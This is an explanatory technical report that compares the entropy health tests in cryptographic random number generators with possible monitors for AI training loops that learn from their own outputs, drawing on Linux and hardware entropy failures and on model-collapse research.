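# Cryptographic Entropy Health Tests as a Model for Monitoring AI Training Loops

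## Background: random number generators and models that train on their own outputs

Entropy health tests are checks inside cryptographic random number generators. They compare a running generator's raw randomness with the behaviour engineers measured when they assessed the design. If the two no longer match, the device raises an alarm and withholds its output. Engineers want these checks because a generator that has lost its source of unpredictability keeps producing bits that usually look random.

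Developers of AI systems face a similar problem. Models increasingly learn from material that they or earlier models produced, such as text, labels, grades and records of past work. A model can stay fluent long after that material has lost any connection with the outside world. Whether a continuous test could detect this loss depends on how closely these models resemble random number generators, so this section first explains how each works.

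### The parts of a random bit generator

Most encryption depends on a key, a string of bits known only to the intended parties. The encryption algorithm is usually public. If a faulty computer picks its 128-bit keys from only a million possible values, an attacker can try them all in moments, however strong the algorithm is.

Ordinary software is a poor source of unpredictable values because the same program with the same input gives the same output every time. Engineers therefore use a physical or system process to supply a small amount of real unpredictability, and an algorithm to stretch it into as many bits as applications need. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) sets out this design in three documents. SP 800-90A specifies the algorithms. SP 800-90B, published in January 2018, covers the sources of unpredictability and how to test them. SP 800-90C, *Recommendation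 for Random Bit Generator (RBG) Constructions* by Barker, Kelsey and colleagues, covers ways to combine the sources with the algorithms. It completed the series in September 2025, thirteen years after the first draft.

A random number generator relies on the unpredictability of its noise source. This source may be dedicated hardware, such as a circuit that samples thermal noise, or a by-product of ordinary computing, such as system time or mouse movements. Barker and colleagues assume that dedicated hardware is generally more reliable, because it is hard to quantify how unpredictable people and network traffic are. Sönmez Turan, Barker and colleagues call the noise source "the root of security" in SP 800-90B, *Recommendation for the Entropy Sources Used for Random Bit Generation* (2018), and warn that no other component can make up for its failure.

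Raw noise is often biased. A circuit might produce 1s seventy per cent of the time, for example. Conditioning is a deterministic step that evens out this bias. It can concentrate the unpredictability already in the noise but cannot add any. Kelsey (2016), in *SP 800-90B Overview*, describes an old conditioning method of John von Neumann's. It takes the bits in pairs, discards 00 and 11, and turns 01 into a 1 and 10 into a 0. If the raw bits are independent, 01 and 10 each have probability 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, so each output bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1. Only about 21 bits remain from every hundred raw bits.

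Health tests examine the raw noise before conditioning, because a good conditioning function can turn badly defective noise into bits that look random. They run at start-up, continuously during operation, and on demand. OpenTitan's *Theory of Operation* describes a hardware block in an open-source chip design that collects noise bits, tests them, conditions them, and then stores them for use. An entropy source consists of a noise source, its health tests, and any conditioning.

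The entropy source feeds a deterministic random bit generator, or DRBG, an algorithm that turns a short secret seed into a long stream. To run at a security strength of 256 bits (an attacker would need about 2²⁵⁶ guesses), a DRBG needs at least 384 bits of unpredictability from its entropy source at the start. Barker and colleagues allow it to produce up to 2⁶⁴ bits. *Randomness* (2023) shows that the output cannot have more entropy than the seed, so if a seed of N bits produces L bits of output, the entropy per bit is at most N/L and shrinks towards zero as the stream grows. The stream is still safe to use because, as far as anyone knows, no feasible computation can tell it from true randomness without the seed. But an attacker who copies the generator's internal state can compute its later output until someone reseeds it with fresh unpredictable input.

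Designers can choose how much contact a generator keeps with an entropy source. SP 800-90C allows a generator that receives only one seed from outside (RBG1), one that has an entropy source on demand (RBG2), and one that draws on its source continuously (RBG3). It also allows a tree of generators on one computer (RBGC), in which only the root has access to an independent source of randomness and every other generator gets its starting seed from its parent.

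### Min-entropy and Shannon entropy

The SP 800-90 series measures unpredictability as min-entropy. For a random value X whose possible outcomes have probabilities p₁, …, pₖ,

H_min(X) = −log₂(max pᵢ).

The min-entropy of X depends only on the probability of its most likely outcome. If that probability is 1/4, the min-entropy is 2 bits, and an attacker who gets one guess succeeds one time in four. Min-entropy reaches its maximum, log₂ k, when all k outcomes are equally likely.

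Machine learning researchers usually log Shannon entropy instead:

H(X) = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ.

Shannon entropy is the average surprise over all outcomes. It sets a lower bound on the average length of a code for transmitting X, as Finzi, Qiu and colleagues explain in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026). The average can be high even when one outcome is easy to guess, which is what worries a cryptographer. For example, if a distribution gives one value probability 1/4 and spreads the remaining 3/4 evenly over 2²⁰ others (about a million), its Shannon entropy is 15.8 bits but its min-entropy is only 2 bits.

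For a language model, the outcomes are usually the possible next tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Diagnosing and Stabilizing RLVR Training through Entropy Dynamics* (2026) computes the Shannon entropy of the next-token probabilities and averages it over positions and sampled answers. *Learning by Surprise* (2024) treats a decline in the entropy of model outputs as a symptom of collapse. *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* (2024), a theoretical study of model collapse, tracks the probability of the most likely output, which reaches 1 when the model can produce only one output. Min-entropy is the negative base-2 logarithm of that probability.

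Neither quantity can be measured from a sequence of outputs alone. Entropy depends on what the observer already knows. An outsider can't predict the output of a DRBG, for example, but anyone who holds the seed can compute all of it. Kelsey states that no set of general-purpose statistical tests can measure the entropy in an arbitrary sequence. The designer has to understand the noise source, model it and estimate its entropy from the model, then use statistical tests as a sanity check. A health test takes this earlier estimate as given and checks whether the source still behaves in line with it. Anyone who wants a health test for a training loop will have to say where the corresponding estimate comes from.

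### Three kinds of learning loop

The simplest loop trains a model on text that a model wrote. In *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026), a model trained on real text writes a synthetic corpus, further training on that corpus produces the next version, and that version writes the next corpus. Because any continued training changes a model, the experiment includes a second lineage from the same starting point, with the same amount of training but a fresh slice of real text each time. The difference between the two lineages is the effect of the loop. A model can also label unlabelled examples and then train on its own labels. Repeated often enough, training of either kind tends to end in model collapse. *No Model Required* (2026) describes collapse as a decline in the entropy of the outputs from generation to generation, while diversity narrows and rare linguistic patterns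 disappear.

Reinforcement learning creates another kind of loop. The model produces many attempts at a task, something scores them, and training makes the high-scoring attempts more likely. The score may come from outside the model, such as from a program that runs its code, a proof checker, or the known answer to a sum. It may also come from the model's own judgement of its work, in which case nothing external enters the loop. The model writes all the attempts in both cases, so the share of model-written material is a poor guide to whether a loop is closed. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) makes this point with self-play, in which a system learns a game by playing against itself. The system generates most of the games, but the rules and the final result are still fixed from outside.

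Agents, models that carry out long tasks with tools, can also learn from stored records of their own work. Sometimes only the model's memory grows and its weights never change. In other systems, the records become training data. *CARE* (2026) describes customer-service agents of this sort, which learn from their own service experience. An external model diagnoses their failures, and a person approves each new version before it is deployed. The designers chose an external model because a model that diagnosed its own failures would reinforce its own errors. In their words, "independent judgment is what grounds the loop". *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (2026) tests that idea in a controlled pilot. It keeps the agent, its tools and its task constant and varies only the evaluator, which is the agent itself, a separate judge inside the loop or an outside check.

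*Heat Death of Generative Models in Closed-Loop Learning* (2024) applies "closed-loop" to any model whose training data include some of its own earlier output. The term also has a stricter sense, which is more useful for a comparison with cryptography. In this sense, a loop is closed when each round's data or reward comes only from the model or its predecessors. External grounding is any input that depends on something other than the model or its predecessors.

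### The comparison as a hypothesis

The table below matches parts of a random number generator with parts of a training loop in which a model learns from its own outputs. Each pairing is a guess, and the last column lists what would have to be true for it to hold.

| Random bit generator | Learning loop | Condition for the pairing |
|---|---|---|
| Noise source | Outside data, measurements, checks or human judgement | The model cannot supply this input itself, and the supply can fail unnoticed |
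| DRBG | Model | Repeated processing adds nothing that was not in the input |
| Reseeding | Adding fresh outside data | A limited dose is enough to restore or protect the loop |
| Health test | Training monitor | Healthy training has a known baseline, and loss of grounding visibly disturbs it |

The reseeding row has some early support. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) concludes that a relatively small amount of real data stabilises repeated training even when synthetic data are abundant. In the tree of generators in SP 800-90C, a generator that reseeds only from its parent may gain nothing if an attacker has compromised both. By analogy, a model that learns only from its predecessor may inherit its faults.

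The comparison between a DRBG and a model is much weaker. In Shannon's theory, deterministic processing cannot increase information, and that describes a DRBG well. Finzi and colleagues argue that the theory misses what learners with limited computing power can gain. AlphaZero, a game-playing system, reached superhuman play using only the rules and a learning algorithm, with no human games. It clearly learned a lot, even though its inputs were short to write down, because computation turned a few rules into usable structure. Running a DRBG for longer does nothing comparable, and its purpose is to leave no structure for an observer to find.

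The analogy also has a problem in the noise-source row. Cryptographers need noise only to be unpredictable, but outside training data matters for its content. Adding random characters to a training set would raise its entropy and teach the model nothing about the world.

### Published work near the comparison

As of December 2026, no published work appears to develop this comparison fully by applying NIST-style health tests to a training loop, though several works come close in different ways.

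*Entropy-Reservoir Bregman Projection* (Chen, 2025) is the closest theoretical work. Chen models each round of a loop as sampling from the current model, mixing in a share λ of some high-entropy "reservoir", and refitting the model to the mixture. Diversity shrinks when λ is zero, but under certain conditions a positive λ keeps it above a floor. Real data, human feedback, a teacher model and web search all count as reservoirs, and Chen advises practitioners to "monitor and budget your entropy flux". The framework comes from information geometry and doesn't use cryptographic methods. It also has the weakness described in the noise-source row, since a uniform random distribution counts as a reservoir too. One of Chen's experiments resembles a health test. When an image generator was trained repeatedly on handwritten digits, the system's internal losses stayed low while its output collapsed.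 The collapse was detected by using a frozen classifier from outside the loop to measure the variety of digits.

Other papers use analogies from physics. *Heat Death of Generative Models in Closed-Loop Learning* puts its analogy in the title, and *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) likens model collapse to a mixing process in statistical mechanics that approaches a degenerate fixed point. These analogies describe a decline but don't suggest where to set an alarm. *Detection Is Not Early Warning* (2026) gives more attention to alarm design. It cites several recent monitors whose designers set the false-alarm rate on runs without the failure, much as engineers do for a noise source. However, those monitors check a model while it generates text, not while it trains.

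*One RNG to Rule Them All* (Prabhu, Gan and Ghodsi, 2026) presents RNGGuard, a tool that finds calls to random number generators in machine-learning software and replaces insecure ones. In one mode, it also runs statistical tests on the numbers during execution, which slows the software significantly. RNGGuard protects the random bits used to shuffle data and set initial weights, so a training run could pass every test even if the model were learning only from its own outputs.

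*Break Step* (Liu and Han, 2026) reports a fault that involves both random number generation and training on a model's own outputs. Liu and Han trained a small language model, StableLM-2-1.6B, on its own text for three generations, using the popular serving software vLLM to produce the text. With the same random seed in every generation, the share of distinct four-word sequences fell from 0.98 to 0.15. With a new seed each generation and everything else unchanged, the share ended at 0.95. The software had given every request in a batch the same random draws, which favored the same words across unrelated texts. Training made those words more likely, and the next generation used the same draws again. Giving each request its own seed removed the effect.

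For a fixed model, each of those requests was a correct sample when taken alone, and Liu and Han point out that no test on a single request could have found the fault. Cryptographers know that a noise source can likewise look excellent in one long recording but produce related sequences each time it restarts. Sönmez Turan and colleagues therefore require 1,000 samples from each of 1,000 restarts, and a comparison across the restarts, before a source can pass validation.

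## Entropy starvation in random number generators

Entropy starvation occurs when a random number generator has to produce output before, or without, receiving enough fresh unpredictable input. This can happen even when the noise source works normally and passes every validation test, if it delivers entropy too slowly to keep up with programs' requests for random numbers.

Heavy demand can have the same effect. Many processors have an instruction, RDRAND, that returns numbers from a generator built into the chip. According to the Intel manual, as quoted in the University of Texas at Austin's *x86-rdrand*, many cores using RDRAND at once could in rare cases draw numbers faster than the hardware can supply them.

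Waiting can fix starvation but not a broken source, whose noise is no longer unpredictable. For example, Safonov (2026), in a proposed change to Linux, describes an AMD processor on which the RDRAND instruction returned zero twenty times in a row. Linux's start-up test of the instruction caught the fault.

Starvation also differs from a leak, in which the generator received enough input but someone else has a copy of its internal state. Virtual machines can cause this by accident. Donenfeld (2022), in *Random number generator enhancements for Linux 5.17 and 5.18*, explains that two machines started from the same snapshot hold the same state and so produce the same "random" numbers. Before a fix in 2022, this problem could last five minutes.

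### Keys made too soon after boot

Routers, firewalls and similar devices often create their encryption keys the first time they start. They usually have no keyboard or mouse, and sometimes no disk, so few unpredictable events occur in their first seconds. In *Mining Your Ps and Qs*, Heninger, Durumeric and colleagues (2012) measured the consequences by scanning the public internet. They collected keys from 12.8 million hosts using TLS, the protocol behind secure websites, and 10.2 million using SSH, a protocol for remote login. From this public data alone, they computed the private keys of 64,081 TLS hosts (0.50 per cent) and 2,459 SSH hosts (0.03 per cent), all of them RSA keys. They also found 43,852 TLS hosts that apparently shared a key with another host because of low entropy.

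An RSA public key contains a number N, the product of two secret primes p and q. Anyone who can factor N can compute the private key, but nobody has publicly factored a well-made N of normal size. Finding the largest common factor of two such numbers, however, takes microseconds. If two devices pick the same p but different q, an attacker can find p this way and compute both private keys.

Here is an example, made up for this report, with very small primes. One device picks 101 and 113 and publishes N₁ = 11,413. Another picks 101 and 127 and publishes N₂ = 12,827. An attacker who has both numbers can apply Euclid's method, which repeatedly replaces the larger number with a remainder:

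12,827 − 11,413 = 1,414

11,413 − 8 × 1,414 = 101

1,414 = 14 × 101

The two values of N share the factor 101, although neither is weak on its own. Dividing each N by 101 gives the other two primes, 113 and 127. The attacker can then compute both private keys, because the private exponent d for a public exponent e satisfies e × d ≡ 1 modulo (p − 1)(q − 1). If both devices use e = 11, the private exponents are 5,091 and 2,291.

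Comparing the 11 million distinct RSA keys pair by pair would have taken about thirty years, so Heninger and colleagues used a faster method that multiplies all the keys together and then looks for shared factors. It took 1.3 hours on a rented computer, cost about $5, and found 2,314 primes that divided 16,717 different public keys. In the oddest case, all 576 cards in the scan from one family of IBM server-management cards had keys built from nine primes, which allow only 36 different keys.

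The researchers traced part of the problem to /dev/urandom, the interface that Linux programs commonly used to get random numbers. It returned output immediately, even if it had received no unpredictable input. On their test machine, Linux held back new input until its entropy estimate reached 192 bits, 66 seconds after start-up. The SSH server had read its seed well before then. The researchers then modified Linux to imitate a simple device without a working clock, started it 1,000 times and read 32 bytes when the SSH server would normally launch. The output was entirely predictable and repeated from one start to the next.

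This explains identical keys, but not why so many keys shared only one prime. Heninger and colleagues found the likely answer in OpenSSL, a widely used cryptographic library, which mixed the current time in seconds into its pool whenever it drew a number. Two devices with the same seed and clock reading would find the same first prime, p. If the clock then ticked over at slightly different points in their searches for the second prime, q, their values of q would differ. The researchers tested this by generating 14 million keys under controlled conditions, and shared factors appeared where the theory predicted. The small amount of fresh input made matters worse by arriving late, because identical keys are easier to notice and don't immediately give a remote attacker the private key, while keys with one common prime look unrelated but can be used to factor each other.

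A generator that started with too little entropy could also stay predictable after the shortage ended. DSA, another system for digital signatures, needs a new secret number for every signature, and signing two different messages with the same number reveals the private key. The team recovered DSA keys used by 105,728 SSH hosts in this way. One SSH program, Dropbear, read a seed when it launched and then added no more randomness until a 32-bit counter overflowed. The researchers found two Dropbear hosts that were producing the same sequence of secret numbers. Sending requests to one host advanced it through the sequence, and sending the same number of requests to the other brought it to the same point. An hour later the two were still synchronized, even though their operating systems might have gathered plenty of entropy by then.

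### A file-system change that stopped computers from starting

Linux already had an interface, /dev/random, that could wait for entropy, but it waited too often, even when the system had more than enough. Heninger and colleagues called this "crying wolf" and recommended an interface that waits only until the generator has its first adequate seed. In 2014 Linux added a system call, getrandom(), that behaves this way, so a program that calls it too early risks a long wait rather than weak keys. Hastings, Fried and Heninger note in *Weak Keys Remain Widespread in Network Devices* that Linux also received a patch for the entropy gap at start-up.

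In September 2019, shortly before the release of Linux 5.3, Darwish reported in *Re: Linux 5.3-rc8* (2019) that a laptop had stopped booting. Its login software had requested 16 bytes from getrandom() about four seconds after start-up. The call returned at 79.6 seconds, and only because Darwish had been typing random keys.

The cause was an improvement to ext4, a Linux file system, that combined many small disk reads into fewer, larger ones. The disk therefore interrupted the processor less often, and Linux used the timing of those interrupts as its noise source. Theodore Ts'o, who was responsible for both ext4 and the random number generator, explained in the same discussion that Linux counted eight interrupts as one bit of entropy and waited for 512 bits, or 4,096 interrupts. Linus Torvalds, who leads Linux development, guessed that the laptop had barely reached this total before the change.

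The laptop's processor also supported RDRAND, but by default Linux didn't count its output towards the entropy total because some users distrusted Intel's hardware. Telling Linux to trust RDRAND made the hang disappear. The shortage was therefore, at least in part, a shortage of entropy that Linux had counted, and the generator's output might have become unpredictable to an outsider long before the total was high enough. On a simpler device without such hardware, the same count could have been accurate or even too high.

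The developers disagreed about what getrandom() should do when it had too little entropy. Ts'o (2019) preferred to let machines hang so that Linux distributions would have to fix their start-up software. If the call returned weak numbers with a success code, a program might use them to generate a long-term private key, and the 2012 scan had shown that such keys could be broken. Torvalds thought that programs requesting secure numbers so early usually didn't need them, and favoured a prominent warning over a hang. He also pointed out that a program receiving weak numbers could not tell how much entropy they held. Ts'o considered this the main danger, but Torvalds saw it as an advantage because programs could not then cause the same hang by checking the result and waiting in a loop.

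Torvalds settled the immediate problem by removing the ext4 improvement from Linux 5.3 just before its release. In *Linux 5.3*, Torvalds (2019) called the removal instructive because the change "wasn't actually buggy". It worked so well that it exposed a problem in an unrelated part of the system. The removal note listed possible long-term fixes, including a time limit on the wait and a new option for programs that needed secure numbers.

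Two weeks later, Torvalds (2019), in *Re: x86/random: Speculation to the rescue*, took a different approach for Linux 5.4, generating entropy instead of waiting for it. The method uses jitter, the small variations in how long processor operations take. When a program is waiting for the generator's first seed, Linux reads a counter of processor cycles and sets a timer for the next clock tick. It then runs its scheduler, the complicated code that decides which program gets the processor next. When the timer goes off, Linux credits one bit of entropy. It mixes the counter reading into the pool, takes a new reading and repeats the process. According to Donenfeld, this can seed the generator in about a second. Linux 5.4 could therefore restore the ext4 improvement.

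The timer is fairly regular, but Torvalds argued that its interaction with the loop is unpredictable because the exact number of cycles depends on the state of the processor's memory caches and the order in which it carries out instructions. If so, one bit of entropy per timer event should be a cautious estimate, but nobody measures it on each machine. Donenfeld, who later overhauled the generator, called the procedure "partially voodoo". Ts'o (2019), in *Re: Stop breaking the CSRNG*, doubted that it would work on very simple processors, particularly if a single oscillator drives every clock in the device. The fix ended the hang on ordinary computers, but it relies on an assumption about hardware instead of waiting for evidence of entropy.

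The jitter method did not work on all hardware either. In 2022 Donenfeld tried to make /dev/urandom also wait for a proper seed, because he expected the jitter method to keep the wait short. The day after the change entered the main version of Linux, developers found that it broke systems on five processor families, including Arm, and Torvalds reversed it.

### A success signal without a random number

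In the 2019 case, getrandom() at least did not falsely indicate that it had a random number. In October 2025, Price (2025) reported that the processor instruction RDSEED had done something close to that. RDSEED, a companion to RDRAND, supplies values for seeding other generators and sets a one-bit flag. According to Intel's description in *RDSEED*, a flag of 1 means that the value is valid. A flag of 0 means that no value was ready, in which case the instruction returns zero and the program should try again.

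Price tested AMD's Zen 5 processors by running two tasks on every core. One repeatedly called the RDSEED instruction, while the other helped to fill about 90 per cent of the memory. Over 10 per cent of the calls that signalled success returned zero. A working 32-bit generator should return zero about once in 4.3 billion calls. AMD (2025) confirmed that the chips might be signalling success when the instruction had failed, and found the fault in its 16-bit and 32-bit forms but not its 64-bit form.

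Shortages were common on these chips even when the flag was right. In a separate stress test, Price found that RDSEED succeeded 3.48 per cent of the time on a single core and 0.33 per cent with many threads. A program that checks the flag can wait during a shortage, but if the flag wrongly signals success, the program continues and builds its seed from zeros.

A 10 per cent failure rate can reduce min-entropy by much more than 10 per cent. Suppose a 32-bit value is zero one time in ten and otherwise evenly spread. Its Shannon entropy is still about 29 bits, but its min-entropy is only 3.3 bits. Four such values make a 128-bit seed. If failures were independent, about a third of these seeds would contain at least one block of zeros, but failures may well cluster under heavy load.

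People would probably not notice the zeros once a DRBG had processed them. In the discussion of Price's patch, Donenfeld worried that RDRAND, which passes everything through a DRBG inside the chip, might be drawing on the same faulty values. An AMD developer said in a follow-up discussion that, as far as they knew, RDRAND was unaffected.

Linux itself had more than enough entropy. Donenfeld estimated that it took 768 bits from RDSEED before first use, and that a 10 per cent loss would leave 688, when it needed only 256. On 64-bit systems, Linux used the unaffected 64-bit form of the instruction anyway. The risk was mainly to programs that called the shorter forms directly.

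AMD offered three workarounds until it could update the chips. Programs could use the 64-bit form of RDSEED, administrators could hide the instruction from software, or programs could treat every zero as a failure and try again. Rejecting zeros causes few unnecessary retries, since a working 32-bit RDSEED hardly ever returns one. But this check would miss a chip stuck on some other value, which is why general health tests check for repetition of any value.

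### Stopping or continuing

None of these failures began with a change to a noise source. Ts'o listed other improvements that had made entropy scarcer during start-up, such as solid-state drives replacing hard disks, network drivers that interrupt the processor less, and start-up scripts that run in parallel and finish sooner. Someone testing only the changed component would have had no reason to check the random numbers. Ts'o concluded that a generator's security depends on the whole system around it.

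Only the 2019 shortage was obvious to users, because getrandom() blocked. It took a scan of the whole internet to find the weak network keys and an unusual stress test to find the AMD fault. Ranking these designs by user complaints alone would therefore have put getrandom() last, even though it was the safest.

However, stopping can lock users out of their machines. The Debian Wiki describes servers that seemed dead after an upgrade because their remote-login software was waiting for entropy, and suggests moving the mouse or sending network traffic to get them to respond. After the Zen 5 report, Linux hid RDSEED on chips that lacked AMD's update, and Gleixner (2025) quotes a report that several users could no longer reach their desktops. Qt, a toolkit for building graphical programs, would not start without the instruction. According to the follow-up discussion of Price's patch, Qt had been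 using the 64-bit form, which worked correctly, but Linux had no way to hide only the faulty forms.

People also work around stops they consider unreasonable. Heninger and colleagues recall that when OpenSSL began to require a proper seed, many developers got past the check by supplying input with no randomness.

Linux now lets programs make part of the choice between waiting for strong random numbers and accepting possibly weak ones. systemd's *Random Seeds* explains that systemd, which starts most other programs on many Linux machines, accepts possibly weak numbers for its internal tables to avoid delaying the boot. A program creating a long-term key can still wait. Developers who put an alarm on a training loop would need a similar rule, because an experimental run can perhaps continue with a warning, while a model about to be released to the public should be held until it has new external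 grounding.

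## How health tests watch an entropy source

SP 800-90B, NIST's standard for entropy sources, requires every source to test its own noise while it runs. The tests must be simple enough to examine every sample without slowing the device, and they must almost never stop a working device. Sönmez Turan and colleagues therefore expect the continuous tests to catch only gross failures. Detecting subtler failures depends on how well the designer understood the source beforehand.

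### The assessment before the tests

Both of NIST's standard tests start from H, the min-entropy of one sample. The designer first estimates H by analyzing the source. A laboratory then applies statistical estimators to at least a million raw samples, and the lowest figure becomes the initial estimate. The designer must also argue that the source is stationary, meaning its probabilities do not drift. Otherwise, comparing the source with an old assessment would prove little. Stationarity will be hard to achieve in a training loop, because training is supposed to change the model's outputs.

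The restart tests then check whether the source produces related sequences each time it starts. Engineers arrange the 1,000 samples from each of the 1,000 restarts in a grid with one row per restart, so the fifth column, for example, holds the fifth sample from every restart. If a source produced an excellent sequence of bits but repeated it after every restart, each row would look random, but each column would contain the same bit 1,000 times.

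The laboratory first counts the most common value in every row and column. If a binary source has an initial estimate of 1 bit per sample, these counts should be near 500, and the source fails if any count is much above 570. NIST chose the threshold so that a sound source has about a 1 per cent chance of failing on any of the 2,000 counts. The laboratory then estimates the min-entropy again, once along the rows and once down the columns. If either result is less than half the initial estimate, the source fails validation. Otherwise, the lowest of the three estimates becomes the assessed H.

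Restart tests take place only during validation. SP 800-90B does not require a device in use to compare its outputs across restarts, so a restart-related fault that develops after validation could go unnoticed.

### When the tests run

Start-up tests run on at least 1,024 consecutive samples after the device powers up or reboots. The source withholds those samples until the tests finish, and may then use or discard them. An earlier draft required 4,096 samples, according to NIST's *Summary of Changes*.

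Continuous tests examine every sample while the source operates. They usually don't delay the output, so applications may receive some bad values before enough evidence accumulates to raise an alarm. On-demand tests repeat at least the start-up tests whenever a user or program requests them. Rebooting the device is an acceptable way to run them.

The designer has to choose a false positive probability, written α. Sönmez Turan and colleagues recommend a value between 2⁻²⁰ (about one in a million) and 2⁻⁴⁰ (about one in a trillion), though designers may go lower. The right choice depends on the speed of the source. At a million samples a second, an α of 2⁻²⁰ could mean a false alarm every second or so, while 2⁻⁴⁰ would mean one about every 13 days. At one sample a second, 2⁻²⁰ would mean one about every 12 days.

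### The Repetition Count Test

The Repetition Count Test detects a source that is stuck on one value. It remembers the latest value and counts how many times in a row that value has appeared. A different value resets the count to 1. If the count reaches a cutoff C, the source raises an alarm. The cutoff is

C = 1 + ⌈−log₂(α) / H⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number.

The formula follows from the definition of min-entropy, under which no value has a probability above 2⁻ᴴ. If the samples are independent, the chance that the next C − 1 samples all match the current one is therefore at most 2 to the power −H(C − 1). The formula gives the smallest C that keeps this chance at or below α. For α = 2⁻²⁰ and H = 2, the cutoff is 1 + 20/2 = 11. A healthy source with four equally likely values reaches this cutoff only if the next ten samples all match the current one, which has probability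 (1/4)¹⁰ = 2⁻²⁰.

The test is poor at detecting anything short of a total failure. Sönmez Turan and colleagues give the example of a source with 8 bits of min-entropy per sample and a cutoff of six, which corresponds to α = 2⁻⁴⁰. If a fault reduces the min-entropy to 4 bits, each sample has a 1 in 16 chance of matching the previous one. An alarm requires five matches in a row, which have a probability of (1/16)⁵, so the test would take about a million samples to detect the fault.

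Much of this delay comes from the choice of α. With α = 2⁻²⁰, the cutoff would be four and the same fault would trigger an alarm after about 4,000 samples, but false alarms would be about 65,000 times as frequent.

### The Adaptive Proportion Test

A value can become far too common without appearing many times in a row. The Adaptive Proportion Test looks for this by taking one sample as a reference and counting how often its value occurs in a fixed window that starts with the reference. The window is 1,024 samples long for a binary source and 512 for any other. If the count reaches the cutoff, the source raises an alarm. Otherwise, the first sample after the window becomes the new reference.

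The cutoff C satisfies Pr(B ≥ C) ≤ α, where B is the number of times that a value with probability 2⁻ᴴ appears in the window. A spreadsheet can calculate C from the binomial distribution. The table shows some of NIST's cutoffs for α = 2⁻²⁰ beside the expected value of B.

| Type of source | Window | H (bits per sample) | Expected count | Cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary | 1,024 | 0.2 | 891 | 941 |
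| Binary | 1,024 | 0.6 | 676 | 748 |
| Binary | 1,024 | 1 | 512 | 589 |
| Non-binary | 512 | 1 | 256 | 311 |
| Non-binary | 512 | 2 | 128 | 177 |
| Non-binary | 512 | 4 | 32 | 62 |
| Non-binary | 512 | 8 | 2 | 13 |

With H = 2, the most common value should appear about 128 times in 512 samples, and the alarm sounds at 177. If a fault made that value appear half the time, half of all windows would start with it, and the count in those windows would rise to about 256. The alarm would probably come within two or three windows.

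This test can detect a fault much faster than the Repetition Count Test. If the 8-bit source from the earlier example falls to 4 bits because only 16 equally likely values remain, each will appear about 32 times in a window. That is well above the cutoff of 13, so the first full window will almost certainly raise an alarm. But if the fault leaves all 256 values equally common and makes the source repeat its previous sample one time in 16, the counts will hardly change, and only the Repetition Count Test could find the fault.

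### How much the tests miss

A test's false positive probability is the chance that it flags a healthy source, and its statistical power is the chance that it detects a particular fault. Hill (2024) argues in *The SP 800-90B Approved Health Tests and Their Cutoffs* that power matters more for security, but that designers usually work with the false positive probability because a source has only one healthy state and many ways to fail. Hill concludes that NIST's procedure gives both approved tests low power for most noise sources.

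The trouble comes from using H to set the cutoffs. In most sources, successive samples are related, so an observer who has seen earlier samples can predict the next one better than the frequency of the most common value would suggest. The assessed H has to allow for this. Hill calls the figure based on frequency alone the "apparent entropy", and it is often far higher than H. Both NIST tests only count matching values, so with a cutoff based on a low H, they detect only an extreme change in frequency.

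Hill (2024), in *[Draft IG D.K] Comments*, gives the example of the Jitter Entropy Library, software that uses processor jitter as its noise source. On one Intel processor, its assessed entropy was a third of a bit per sample and its apparent entropy was 7.69 bits. At the apparent entropy, the most common value should appear only two or three times in a window of 512 samples. With α = 2⁻³⁰, NIST's procedure gave a cutoff of 459, whereas a cutoff based on the apparent entropy would have been 18. For the test to have even a 0.7 per cent chance of detecting a halving of the apparent entropy in a given window, the cutoff would have to be 44 or lower.

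The low assessment was reasonable, because apparent entropy is only an upper limit on true entropy, and underestimating entropy is safer than overestimating it. After a large fall in apparent entropy, the source might still deliver a third of a bit per sample. But such a fall suggests that something has broken, in which case the old assessment may no longer apply.

NIST lets designers justify cutoffs based on other estimates, and Hill recommends doing so. For the same test and window, a lower cutoff catches every sequence that a higher one would catch, plus some that the higher one would miss. Hill also recommends longer windows for many sources, although these can delay the alarm. The safest way to choose a cutoff is to measure false alarms on real data, but by Hill's rule of thumb, this takes about 5.4 billion samples for a 512-sample window and α = 2⁻²⁰.

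Better cutoffs would still miss some faults. A source that produced 0101010101 forever would be predictable, but it would pass both NIST tests because it would never produce the same value twice in a row, and each bit would appear exactly 512 times in a window of 1,024. Sönmez Turan and colleagues mention such periodic output as a possible failure, and require designers to document the failures they know or suspect and add tests for them. The documented failures should include those an attacker might cause.

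OpenTitan's chip design checks for the alternating pattern with a Markov test, which counts how often neighbouring bits differ. They should differ about half the time in a healthy source, but in the alternating pattern they always differ. The same test can find the opposite fault, in which bits tend to repeat but 0s and 1s remain equally common. The designers could add this test because they had considered how their source might fail. Hill commented in March 2024, however, that validators were treating NIST's requirement for a list of failures as optional.

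### The standard for substitute tests

Designers may replace NIST's tests with their own if the replacements detect two kinds of fault:

- If one value appears more than 100/H times in a row, the test must detect it with a probability of at least 99 per cent.
- If the probability of some value rises from 2⁻ᴴ to at least 2 to the power −H/2, the test must have at least a 50 per cent chance of noticing within 50,000 samples.

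For H = 2, the first rule covers runs of more than 50 identical values, and the second covers a value whose probability rises from 1/4 to 1/2. The second rule, which describes a source whose min-entropy has halved, is lenient because a source could produce 50,000 bad samples and still have an even chance of escaping detection. Hill calculates that a test with a 512-sample window could meet this rule with only a 0.7 per cent chance of raising the alarm in each window.

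In practice, NIST's own tests did not have to meet even this standard. Hill wrote in March 2024 that validators had not been enforcing any requirement on the statistical power of the approved tests. An earlier draft of SP 800-90B discussed the chance of detecting a 50 per cent loss of entropy, but NIST removed this from the final version.

A draft of new guidance would have required a 50 per cent chance of detection within a single window for sources with samples wider than 8 bits. Hill objected that this was 34 to 71 times the power required of substitute tests, and that some sources could not achieve it with the recommended false positive probabilities.

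### Why the tests use raw noise

If a noise source gets stuck at zero and a DRBG takes 384 zeros from it as a seed, the DRBG will still produce a long stream that looks random. The stream would pass both NIST tests and a large collection of general randomness tests, but anyone who guessed that the seed was all zeros could compute every bit. AMD's Zen 5 fault could have given such a seed to a program that trusted the success signal.

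The fault is obvious if the tests examine the raw noise instead. For a binary source with H = 1 and α = 2⁻²⁰, the Repetition Count Test raises an alarm at the 21st consecutive zero. Kelsey and Mittmann (2023) explain in *Tailored Health Tests for Physical Entropy Sources* that when an entropy source fails, the DRBG keeps running normally, so the user sees a product that works but is insecure.

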